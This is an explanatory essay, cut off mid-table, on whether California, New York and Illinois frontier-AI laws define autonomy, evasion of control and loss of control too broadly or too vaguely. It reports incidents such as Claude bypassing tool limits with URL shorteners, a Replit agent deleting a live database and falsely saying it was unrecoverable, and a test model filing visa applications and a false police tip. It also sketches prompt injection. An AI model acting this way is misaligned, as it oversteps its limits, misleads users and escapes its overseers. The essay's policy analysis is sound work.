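# Are legal definitions of AI catastrophe that turn on model autonomy too broad or too vague?

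## What the laws say about models that act on their own

Since 2024, legislators in California, New York and Illinois have passed bills about a small class of very capable AI models that they fear could contribute to a catastrophe. The bills mostly require documentation from developers, who must publish a safety plan, assess risks and tell a state office when something goes wrong. Each bill needs to define catastrophe to settle what the plan must cover and which incidents developers must report. In all of them, part of the definition concerns what a model does with no person in charge of it. Critics object that this part is too broad, or too vague to comply with. Others think it is narrow, or even too narrow to catch real events. Much of the dispute is about a few phrases in the definitions.

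California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines the models in question, frontier models, as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. New York and Illinois have since based their own laws on it. The count includes fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

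An AI agent is a system in which a model takes a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser, a programming environment or a payment account, often without a person approving each one. California's and New York's definitions never mention agents; they describe conduct. A convenient name for such a provision is an autonomy clause, meaning one that makes a model's unsupervised conduct, or its evasion of control, part of the definition of a catastrophe or an incident. An evasion clause is the kind of autonomy clause that refers to a model escaping or resisting the control of its developer or user. (SB 53 also describes any AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", but that phrase sorts nothing in or out.)

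### Why legislators name autonomy

SB 53 opens with findings that explain the legislature's reasons for the law. One finding traces catastrophic risk to malicious use and malfunction, and gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. Loss of control is roughly a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop a system. It can happen without anyone using the model to cause harm, so a definition that covered only misuse would leave it out.

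Legislative documents show that lawmakers feared models acting on their own. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1047, the state's first attempt at such a law, presented the bill as a way to guard against "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems", which a source it quoted said might end in human extinction. Staff took a calmer tone in a later Assembly analysis, writing that a frontier model might help to cure a disease or design a pandemic, and might automate office work or "become autonomous and disrupt critical infrastructure". In New York, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. A release on the New York State Senate website listed society's loss of control over general-purpose AI among the dangers and promised safety plans against "automated crime".

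Drafters also had to deal with the fact that a model cannot legally commit a crime, so one that drains bank accounts has not legally stolen anything. The clauses therefore cover conduct that would be a crime if a human had done it.

New York's legislature later copied most of California's findings almost word for word. It kept the sentence about catastrophic risks but left out the part about malfunctions and loss of control. It still copied the operative definitions intact.

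### Planning for a catastrophe and reporting an incident

Legislators have put autonomy clauses to two uses, and it is easy to run them together.

In planning rules, the clause helps define a catastrophe that the developer must prepare for, even if nothing has happened. The developer considers whether its model could cause one, records how it tests for that and how it would respond, and keeps the document up to date. In reporting rules, the clause helps define an incident that the developer must disclose within a set time. Broad wording in a planning definition makes the safety document longer, but in an incident definition it increases the number of reports due and the number of occasions on which a developer can break the law by failing to report.

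### The wording from SB 1047 to Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) passed both houses at the end of August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The bill defined the "critical harms" that developers would have had to plan for. One kind was mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a model's own conduct. The model had to act with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct had to cause death, great bodily injury or loss of property in a way that, for a human, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties". It listed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure separately, with no condition about supervision, and also covered other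 grave harms of comparable severity.

SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident", which it defined as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm by any of four means. The first was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The others were theft or escape of the model's weights (its learned numbers), critical failure of the controls on it, and unauthorised use of it to cause or materially enable critical harm.

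New York's legislature reused much of SB 1047's language in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), which it passed on June 12, 2025, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S06953*. The bill raised the damage threshold to $1 billion and replaced "mass casualties" with 100 people killed or seriously injured. It required the model to act with "no meaningful human intervention", while SB 1047 had required only that oversight be "limited". The crime condition stayed nearly the same. The incident definition kept SB 1047's phrase about autonomous behaviour that no user requested. Both bills qualified that phrase, and New York's required the incident to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so unrequested behaviour alone was not reportable under either bill.

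Neither bill's definition of catastrophe had an evasion clause. The closest provision in the RAISE Act required safety protocols to describe how the developer tested whether a model could evade the control of the developer or a user in a way that made critical harm more likely.

SB 53 moved evasion of control into the definition. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes the bill as an attempt to codify the group's recommendations on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. For planning, the definition covers a model that either evades control or, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", engages in conduct that is a cyberattack or matches a short list of crimes. The incident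 definition no longer includes the phrase about behaviour that no user requested.

New York then rewrote its own law to match California's SB 53. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a near-verbatim copy of SB 53, and that legislators bargained some stronger measures back in. She signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that they would amend it. The original text took effect on March 19, 2026, ninety days after signature, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amending act (New York State Senate, 2026) became law on March 27, according to LegiPlex. It repealed the original article, put California's definitions in its place and set a new start date of January 1, 2027. If those dates are right, the older and broader wording was in force for eight days.

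Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. The definition of catastrophic risk in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* opens with the same wording and minimum harm threshold as California's. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the rest of the definition, including the evasion clause, is consistent with the other two states' laws. The reporting deadlines come from McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm note on the bill written before it was signed. The penalties come from a weaker source, Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat With Tough New Safety* (2026), a news item that cites the bill text and also predates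 the signature.

| Text | Words on autonomy | Harm floor for a catastrophe | Whom it binds | Duties and maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | Catastrophe: "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", plus conduct that would be a crime. Incident: autonomous behaviour "other than at the request of a user" | Mass casualties (no number) or $500 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, and of some costly fine-tuned versions | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk; report in 72 hours. 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% |
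| RAISE Act, New York, as passed June 2025 | Catastrophe: "no meaningful human intervention", plus conduct that would be a crime. Incident: as in SB 1047 | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Safety protocol, no deployment at unreasonable risk; report in 72 hours. $10 million, then $30 million |
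| SB 53, California, 2025 | Catastrophe: "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", plus a cyberattack or named crime; or evading control. Incident: "loss of control"; deceiving the developer | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | Frontier developers; heavier duties on large ones | Published framework, which the developer must follow; report in 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent. $1 million per violation |
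| RAISE Act, New York, as amended March 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, except academic research | Same framework, plus a disclosure statement; report in 72 hours, or 24 if imminent. $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Same in substance as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Frontier developers; heavier duties on large ones | Framework and independent audits; report in 72 hours, or 24 if imminent. $1 million, then $3 million, per Hoodline |

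### How SB 53 nests its clauses

Three states now share SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk." It is one long sentence, and its clauses about autonomy are the most deeply nested.

The outer level of the definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will contribute materially to great harm. The harm must arise from a single incident and involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property lost or damaged. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. Because the definition covers harm that might happen, a catastrophic risk can exist before anyone is hurt.

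Only then does the text turn to what the model is doing in that incident. There are three possibilities:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and the conduct is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense) if a human did it.
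- It evades the control of its frontier developer or user.

The clause on unsupervised conduct applies only when a model acts without human supervision and its conduct looks criminal. The nine-word evasion clause lists no crimes and doesn't mention supervision, so only the outer levels of the definition limit it.

Suppose that an agent with access to a company's accounts, and nobody watching it, sends out false invoices and collects $1.2 billion in one episode. The unsupervised-conduct clause covers this, because it would be theft by false pretense if a human did it and the damage exceeds the minimum. Suppose instead that the agent wipes a cloud provider's records by mistake, causing the same amount of damage. Destroying property is not on the list of crimes, so the clause applies only if the deletion counts as a cyberattack. Under SB 1047, or the RAISE Act as first passed, the question would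 have been whether a person who did the same would have committed any crime requiring at least gross negligence. If the agent wipes the records after evading restrictions set by its developer, the evasion clause covers the case, whether or not the deletion resembles a crime and whether or not someone was watching.

The definition excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that the model outputs, if anyone could find similar information from a source other than a foundation model (the broader class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models). The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk from harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model does not materially contribute to the harm. None of the three mentions autonomy, though the third could matter for agents, which always combine a model with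 other software.

### What a developer must report

SB 53 uses the separate term "critical safety incident" for events that a frontier developer must report. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. "Loss of control" of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
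4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The items on the list have different harm thresholds. For a catastrophic risk that materialises, the full definition of that risk applies, including its minimum level of harm. The threshold for loss of control is much lower, since bodily injury to one person is enough and the injury need not be serious. But property damage does not count there, so a model that escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone would meet neither threshold. Deception requires no harm, but it is subject to the two qualifications about evaluations and catastrophic risk, and it must be directed at the developer rather than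 a user.

SB 53 does not define "loss of control." The phrase appears in the findings, in this list and in a parallel list for whistleblowers, but the text does not explain it or tie it to the clause about a model "evading the control" of a developer or user. A natural reading, though only an inference, is that evasion is one way of losing control, and that a model could also get out of control without evading anyone, for instance through a malfunction. The act does not define "cyberattack" or "meaningful" either. For all such gaps, the legislature gave courts only a general instruction to construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes.

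Drafters outside U.S. state legislatures have treated loss of control as a separate category. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for companies that supply general-purpose models, has an entry for it. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines a "loss-of-control scenario".

SB 53 contains two versions of its definitions. The version in the Labor Code, which protects employees who report dangers, refers to foundation models where the main version refers to frontier models, so it reaches smaller systems. It also counts property damage from a theft of model weights. Its entries on loss of control and deception otherwise match those in the main version.

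New York's amended act covers the same four kinds of incident, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the same four in Illinois. In California, a frontier developer has 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. In New York, the developer has 72 hours, which can begin earlier, once it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. McDermott describes the same trigger in Illinois. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to report it to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

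### Whom the laws bind, and what a breach costs

The planning duties fall mainly on large frontier developers. SB 53 requires them to publish a framework that covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors and the response to critical safety incidents. Another of the ten, which directly concerns autonomy, is the risk from the company's internal use of its models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The corresponding duties in Illinois begin on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

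The reporting duty is wider and covers every frontier developer in both California and New York, whatever its revenue. But the penalty sections of both laws provide for fines only when a *large* frontier developer fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report a critical safety incident breaks the law, but neither penalty section sets a fine for it. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties.

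The current laws also differ from their predecessors in what counts as a violation. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the definition of critical harm, including its autonomy clause, helped determine whether a model could be released. SB 1047's penalties rose with the model's computing cost, and for a model that cost $100 million in computing, a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a $10 million penalty. SB 53 and New York's amended act don't prohibit releasing such models, and a catastrophe in which a model evades control does not itself violate either law. Their autonomy clauses affect what large developers must assess and write about, and when any frontier developer must notify the state. In California, a large developer that fails to meet these requirements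 faces a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

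## The objection that the clauses catch ordinary agents and routine malfunctions

Vendors sell AI agents on the promise that a customer can state a goal and leave the steps to the software. Autonomy clauses treat unrequested or unsupervised conduct as one mark of a catastrophe or a reportable incident. Critics object that some of these clauses, read literally, describe an agent that works as advertised. They describe a malfunctioning agent even better, although software departs from its instructions every day without endangering anybody. On this view the clauses are over-inclusive, meaning that they cover cases outside the law's purpose. Vagueness is a separate complaint, since a perfectly clear rule could still cover every coding assistant on the market.

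Fewer critics have made this charge in detail than the volume of opposition would suggest.

### What the critics wrote

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) published its objections to SB 1047 in April 2024. On May 8, the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA 2024) joined CalChamber and eight other trade groups in a letter to the state Senate's Appropriations Committee. They argued that the bill regulated AI technology instead of its high-risk applications, and that its standards were "overbroad, vague, and impractical". Among many examples, they said that the term "hazardous capability" covered abilities that appear only after outside experts modify a model, that developers would answer for uses they had no control over, and that operators of computing clusters would have to guess which customers meant to deploy a covered model.

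The signatories raised autonomy once, in a bullet point about incident reports. Under that spring's draft, an incident occurred when a model autonomously engaged in "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user had requested. The signatories objected that the bill never defined "unsafe", which left developers "to guess if they must report an incident". CalChamber's article contains the same sentence, so the two documents make one complaint, which concerns vagueness more than breadth. Legislators later dropped both "unsafe" and "sustained sequence". That removed the undefined word, but the remaining phrase, taken alone, covered more conduct than the old one. Only the requirement that an incident demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm still narrowed it.

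Other opponents of SB 1047 objected to different parts of the bill. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* criticized the threat of perjury charges and the duty to report incidents involving modified versions of a model. Its main example, taken from the policy analyst Dean Ball, was an attacker who has a model polish a phishing email to a wastewater plant, and the model does exactly what its user asks. The AI developer Anthropic gave the amended bill cautious support in August 2024, and THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) lists short notice periods for incident reports among the company's remaining concerns.

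The campaign against New York's RAISE Act followed a similar pattern. AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI, objected to the "unreasonable risk" standard. It also called the 72-hour reporting rule infeasible for developers who publish their models' weights, but its example was unauthorised access to those weights, with no mention of models acting alone. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* concentrated on the attorney general's discretion. (It also put the harm floor at 100 million people seriously hurt, where the bill had 100, so it is an unsteady guide to the bill's breadth.)

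Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came closest to making this objection. After the RAISE Act passed in June 2025, he wrote on X that it was "overly broad/unclear in some of its key definitions", as quoted by Reason Foundation. He singled out the definition of "safety incident" and predicted "unnecessary over-reporting" that would distract developers from serious problems. That definition included the phrase about autonomous behaviour that no user requested, so his criticism covers the phrase, though he did not mention it specifically. Assemblymember Bores replied that the first report could be short and that financial firms already report cyber incidents within 72 hours.

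Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, which also requires incident reporting but lacks the disputed phrase. *Anthropic Backs SB 53* (Ticong, 2025) reported the endorsement that September. The endorsement is consistent with the idea that the old incident definition was the problem, but does not prove it, because SB 53 also differs from the original RAISE Act in other ways, such as not banning the release of risky models.

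None of these critics went through the autonomy wording phrase by phrase, and some phrases are much more open to the charge of breadth than others.

### How ordinary conduct fits the words

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both included a clause covering a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a login bug. The agent reads thirty files, installs a missing software package, runs the tests, notices a second bug and fixes that too. On a generous reading, the request covers any sensible step towards fixing the login bug, so only the second fix falls outside it. On a strict reading, the request covers only the login fix itself, so reading the files, installing the package and running the tests fall outside it too. Neither bill specifies which reading applies.

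The strict reading would cover nearly the whole product category. Fortune (2025) reported that companies were increasingly positioning coding tools as autonomous agents that generate, edit and deploy finished code, and that Claude Opus 4 had coded by itself for nearly seven hours on one project. Many customers who cannot program now build software by describing what they want in plain language. They could not request the individual steps because they do not know what the steps are. Other agents run on a schedule at night or start when another agent calls them, with no user making a request.

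Both bills addressed this objection by requiring an increased risk of critical harm. A critic can reply that they set no minimum size for the increase. An agent might, for example, find an administrator's password in a settings file and use it to finish a harmless chore, but the same tendency would be alarming in a system that runs a power station. A cautious lawyer with 72 hours to decide could well treat the episode as evidence of increased risk and file a report. This is probably the best argument that the old definition was too broad, and it depends on the definition not requiring the increase to be "material".

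SB 53 and its copies in New York and Illinois use different wording, a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and critics can point to a real case that fits it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists Claude's use of URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool as one of four categories of unwanted behaviour. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic had set those length limits to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks. Claude therefore got around a safety control that its developer had imposed, which matches the evasion clause about as literally as any case could, yet Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all the cases in its paper minimal.

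Adding "or user" widens the clause again. A user controls a model mostly by instructing it, and models often miss instructions. "Evading" suggests more than misreading a sentence, but the statute leaves open whether the evasion must have a purpose. The developer's control can also conflict with the user's. A model that refuses to give its user the recipe for a nerve agent is resisting the user because the developer trained it to. Legislators did not mean to cover this kind of refusal, but the wording does not exclude it.

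In practice, the harm floor removes most of this objection, because a missed instruction or a refusal counts only if it carries a foreseeable and material risk of harm on that scale. The remaining objection is that developers will have to write longer planning documents.

SB 53's reporting rule for "loss of control" is more vulnerable to this objection, because a single bodily injury is enough harm to trigger it. Suppose an agent that books transport for a clinic ignores a correction to an address, and a patient falls and is bruised while waiting in the wrong place. If ignoring the correction counts as a loss of control and caused the fall, the model's developer must report the incident to the state. The causal link is far-fetched, but the example involves only a routine malfunction and a minor injury, so critics of the current laws would have a stronger case with it than with the evasion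 clause.

The broadest wording is in the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Congress has not enacted. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes an AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions and one that operates beyond the scope that people intended for it. Neither phrase mentions harm or crime. Search Engine Journal reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission of an online form but submitted it several times, apparently expecting another confirmation page. Many people have made the same mistake at an online checkout, yet it is clearly behavior contrary to instructions.

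The same model did something more disturbing that was arguably *not* contrary to its instructions. While working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, it sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that its instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting destructive content but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms. To cover the police tip, a drafter therefore needs the words about intended scope, which are the hardest to limit because developers sell general-purpose models for uses that nobody has listed in advance.

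### Four events against the clauses

Two hypothetical cases illustrate everyday problems with agents. In the first, an agent gets a permission error when it tries to save a file, so it finds another way to save it. In the second, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and the agent follows instructions that a stranger planted in the page (an attack called prompt injection) and emails out some of the user's files.

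The third event actually happened. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. Despite a freeze he had declared on changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune. It then told him that he could not restore the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that he tried the rollback function anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that development and live databases would be separated. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, cites "permanent data loss" in explaining its label,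 but the loss was not permanent if Lemkin's account is right.

The fourth event also happened. Anthropic was testing an unreleased model on a practice copy of a U.S. government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model found the real form and submitted that. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) identifies these submissions as visa applications on a live State Department site. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* reports 20 submissions, one in May and 19 in August 2026. All were incomplete, and a department spokesman said the department processed none of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

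The table is based on the assumptions that a frontier model was behind each event and that each text was in force at the time. For the Replit case, the first is unconfirmed because the press accounts do not identify the model Replit's agent used, and the second is false for SB 53, which took effect only in 2026.

| Event | Older incident wording (SB 1047, original RAISE Act) | SB 53's two autonomy clauses | Federal bill's phrases | What releases the event |
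|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gets round a permission error | Fits, if the user's request did not extend to the second route | Evasion: arguable. Unsupervised conduct: no listed crime | Beyond intended scope: arguable | State texts: no demonstrable rise in critical-harm risk; far below the harm floor. Federal phrases: nothing |
| Planted web text makes agent send out files | Unrequested, but "autonomously" is doubtful when an outsider gave the command | Evasion: doubtful. Unsupervised conduct: possibly a cyberattack or theft | Contrary to instructions: fits | As above |
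| Replit agent deletes a database | Fits | Evasion of a user: fits on a plain reading. Unsupervised conduct: deletion is not a listed crime, unless it is a cyberattack | Contrary to instructions: fits | State texts: one recoverable database, so the same conditions fail. Federal phrases: nothing |
| Test model files 20 visa applications | Fits; nobody asked for live filings | Evasion: arguable. Unsupervised conduct: no listed crime | Beyond intended scope: fits | State texts: no injury, no large loss, no demonstrated link to a catastrophe. Federal phrases: nothing |

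SB 53's deception entry doesn't cover any of the four either, because it applies only to deception of the *developer*, and the Replit agent's false report went to a user.

Under the state texts, then, the autonomy wording covers nearly every case, but the conditions attached to it exclude nearly all of them. A critic can fairly complain that the result depends heavily on the words "demonstrable" and "material". Still, no state's definition, applied as a whole, clearly requires a report on any of the four.

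It is also debatable whether the visa filings were routine. Anthropic considered its new cases much less severe than the security breaches it had disclosed earlier, but the White House's Super Intelligence Force, in a statement quoted by NDTV Profit, described "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". The over-inclusion argument depends on some agreement about which malfunctions are ordinary, and here the developer and the government did not agree.

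Hoefer reports that in October 2026 three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident". The definition covers an agent whose significant uninstructed actions compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. Hoefer thinks the visa filings look a lot like a control incident. The guidance does not treat actions that an adversary directs, as in prompt injection, as a control incident's primary cause, so it separates these from uninstructed actions, while the phrase "contrary to instructions" lumps the two together. The definition is broader than those in the state laws because it requires no harm, which is easier to accept in voluntary guidance than in a law that imposes fines.

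### How rare dangers get lost among common faults

The damage a broad definition does depends on how often agents misbehave harmlessly, and developers expect such misbehavior regularly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists bypassing explicit denials, exceeding permissions and misleading users about obstacles among the failures the company tests for, and describes tracking such tests across generations of models. The page gives no rate for ordinary use, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

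Suppose that agents built on one company's models run 50 million sessions a year, and that in one session in 1,000 an agent does something that fits the broadest wording, such as ignoring an instruction or working round a restriction. That makes 50,000 events a year. If the company reports them all and ten reveal a step towards a catastrophe, then one report in 5,000 matters, and an office that opens 250 days a year receives 200 reports a day.

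Wider use of agents does not raise the share of reports that involve dangerous events. If *N* is the number of sessions, *m* the rate of events that fit the definition and *d* the rate of dangerous ones, that share is *dN*/*mN*, or *d*/*m*. Ten times as many sessions would produce 500,000 reports, and one in 5,000 would still involve a dangerous event. The share would rise only if agents had fewer harmless faults or the rule were narrower.

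Now suppose the law adds a condition like the one in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, that the event must demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, and the company's reviewers apply it well. They report nine of the ten dangerous events and mistakenly report 1% of the 49,990 harmless ones, or about 500. The state receives 509 reports, about two a day, and roughly one in 57 concerns a dangerous event. Most reports are still false alarms, as with any screening test for a rare disease, and one dangerous event goes unreported.

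Reviewing the filtered reports may be worthwhile even if only one in 57 matters. If each report takes up $1,000 of officials' time (another invented figure), 509 reports cost about half a million dollars a year, which is small beside a harm floor of $1 billion. Unfiltered reports would cost $50 million, and officials would still have to find the ten that mattered. This is therefore a strong objection to a mandatory reporting rule built on the federal bill's two phrases, but a weak one to the state texts, none of which required unfiltered reporting.

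The example also assumes that knowing about harmless malfunctions has no value, and Hoefer disagrees. He argues that an accident shows what failed once, while near-misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, and that a body of reports can reveal which alarming events rarely lead to harm. If he is right, many of the 49,990 reports contain some information, but periodic totals would probably convey it better than thousands of individual notices, each due within 72 hours.

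### The harms that critics allege

Clark described how over-reporting harms developers, because writing up trivial events takes staff away from serious ones. It would harm regulators too. With separate laws in California, New York and Illinois, one event can require three notices on two different timetables.

A broad definition might also make companies less willing to look for incidents. SB 53's reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that never reviews its agents' logs will have few to report. Anthropic found its October cases only in late September, weeks or months after the events, and Philadelphia's police called the delay over the false tip unacceptable, according to Search Engine Journal. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the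 next incident. A diligent company would produce more of these reports about itself under a broader definition. This seems a more serious worry than the volume of reports, although nobody has shown that companies have avoided looking for this reason.

A broad definition could also encourage defensive product design. If any unrequested step might be reportable, a prudent developer would build products that ask permission at each step, refuse long tasks or record everything that customers do. SIIA and its co-signers raised the last of these for open models, where reporting would require developers to monitor all downstream uses. But such restraint can't all be blamed on the law, because developers often choose it anyway. After the deletion, Replit began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot touch live code. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα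 στις ΗΠΑ* reports that Anthropic responded to its own findings by cutting off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. Such measures have a drawback, since OpenAI warns that models increasingly recognise artificial test environments, which makes the results less informative. But a legal definition is responsible only for caution that companies would not have shown without it, and critics have not tried to measure that.

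The last alleged harm is stigma. SB 53 puts a model that acts without meaningful oversight in the same sentence as chemical weapons and murder. A hospital's lawyer or an insurer might conclude that an agent that works unattended is legally suspect, even though the act neither bans such agents nor requires a license for them. The worry follows from the trade groups' complaint about regulating technology instead of its uses, but it is the most speculative of the four. The letters name no customer who turned down an agent on these grounds, and a year after the fight over SB 1047 began, Fortune found companies increasingly advertising their coding tools' autonomy. However, neither California nor New York had such a law in force then, so the marketing is weak evidence of how buyers react to one.

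## The objection that the clauses are too vague to comply with

Engineers who call an autonomy clause vague usually mean that they have read it and still don't know what to log, test or report. Litigators may mean that the clause is so unclear that the U.S. Constitution bars the state from enforcing it. Courts call such a law void for vagueness. A clause can leave engineers unsure how to comply and still be constitutional, because American courts expect businesses to tolerate a good deal of uncertainty.

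### What developers cannot tell from the text

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, called SB 1047 "rife with ambiguities" in a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. The firm objected that the bill's definition of artificial intelligence relied on undefined words such as "outputs", "influence" and "environments". It also objected that developers needed safety protocols that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, when the bill specified only that this phrase did not mean certainty. The firm accepted that courts could settle such terms over time, but it expected the uncertainty to hold developers back in the meantime.

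Unclear wording mattered more under SB 1047 because the bill required an officer to certify, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms a model might cause. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. The firm cited research on financial disclosure that found that analysts made worse decisions when companies disclosed too much.

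Neither of the firm's examples concerned autonomy. SB 53 has since dropped the "reasonable assurance" standard and the perjury certificate, although it defines AI in much the same way. Critics of later laws have been less detailed. Clark called the RAISE Act's definitions "overly broad/unclear", which doesn't separate breadth from vagueness. The AI Alliance objected to the term "unreasonable risk" in a ban on releasing models, but New York has since repealed that ban. A critic who thinks the autonomy clauses are vague therefore has to start from their wording, and four words cause most of the difficulty.

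"Autonomously", in the older incident definitions, does not indicate how many unrequested steps are too many.

The word "meaningful" still appears in the phrase "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An agent is clearly supervised if someone checks every payment before it goes out, but not if nobody ever looks. It is harder to say whether supervision is meaningful when a manager reads a summary each evening or a clerk clicks "approve" 300 times an hour.

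"Control" could mean that people can stop a system, that they can steer it, or that it does what it is told. An agent that ignores a correction but halts when someone presses a button is under control in the first sense but not the third.

"Evading" may or may not require a purpose, and it is also unclear whether a model evades a monitor that has crashed.

Suppose a frontier model directs the forklifts in a warehouse. A supervisor presses pause, but the model finishes its queued moves, and within ninety seconds a forklift breaks a worker's foot. Everything then stops, and the system is running normally by the afternoon. The developer has 15 days in California, and will have 72 hours in New York, to decide whether this was a "loss of control", a phrase that SB 53 does not define.

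### How far experts disagree about loss of control

A legislature can safely leave a technical term undefined if people in the field already agree on what it means. Researchers do not agree on what "loss of control" means. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, gives one definition. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives another. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, gives two versions of a third. The table applies each of them, and the federal AI Risk Evaluation Act, to the forklift.

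| Definition | What counts as loss of control | Does the forklift case fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Human oversight does not adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, and the unintended results are potentially catastrophic | Probably not: oversight failed briefly, but the result was one broken foot |
| Bengio and colleagues | General-purpose AI operates outside anyone's control, and getting control back is extremely costly or impossible | No: control returned within ninety seconds |
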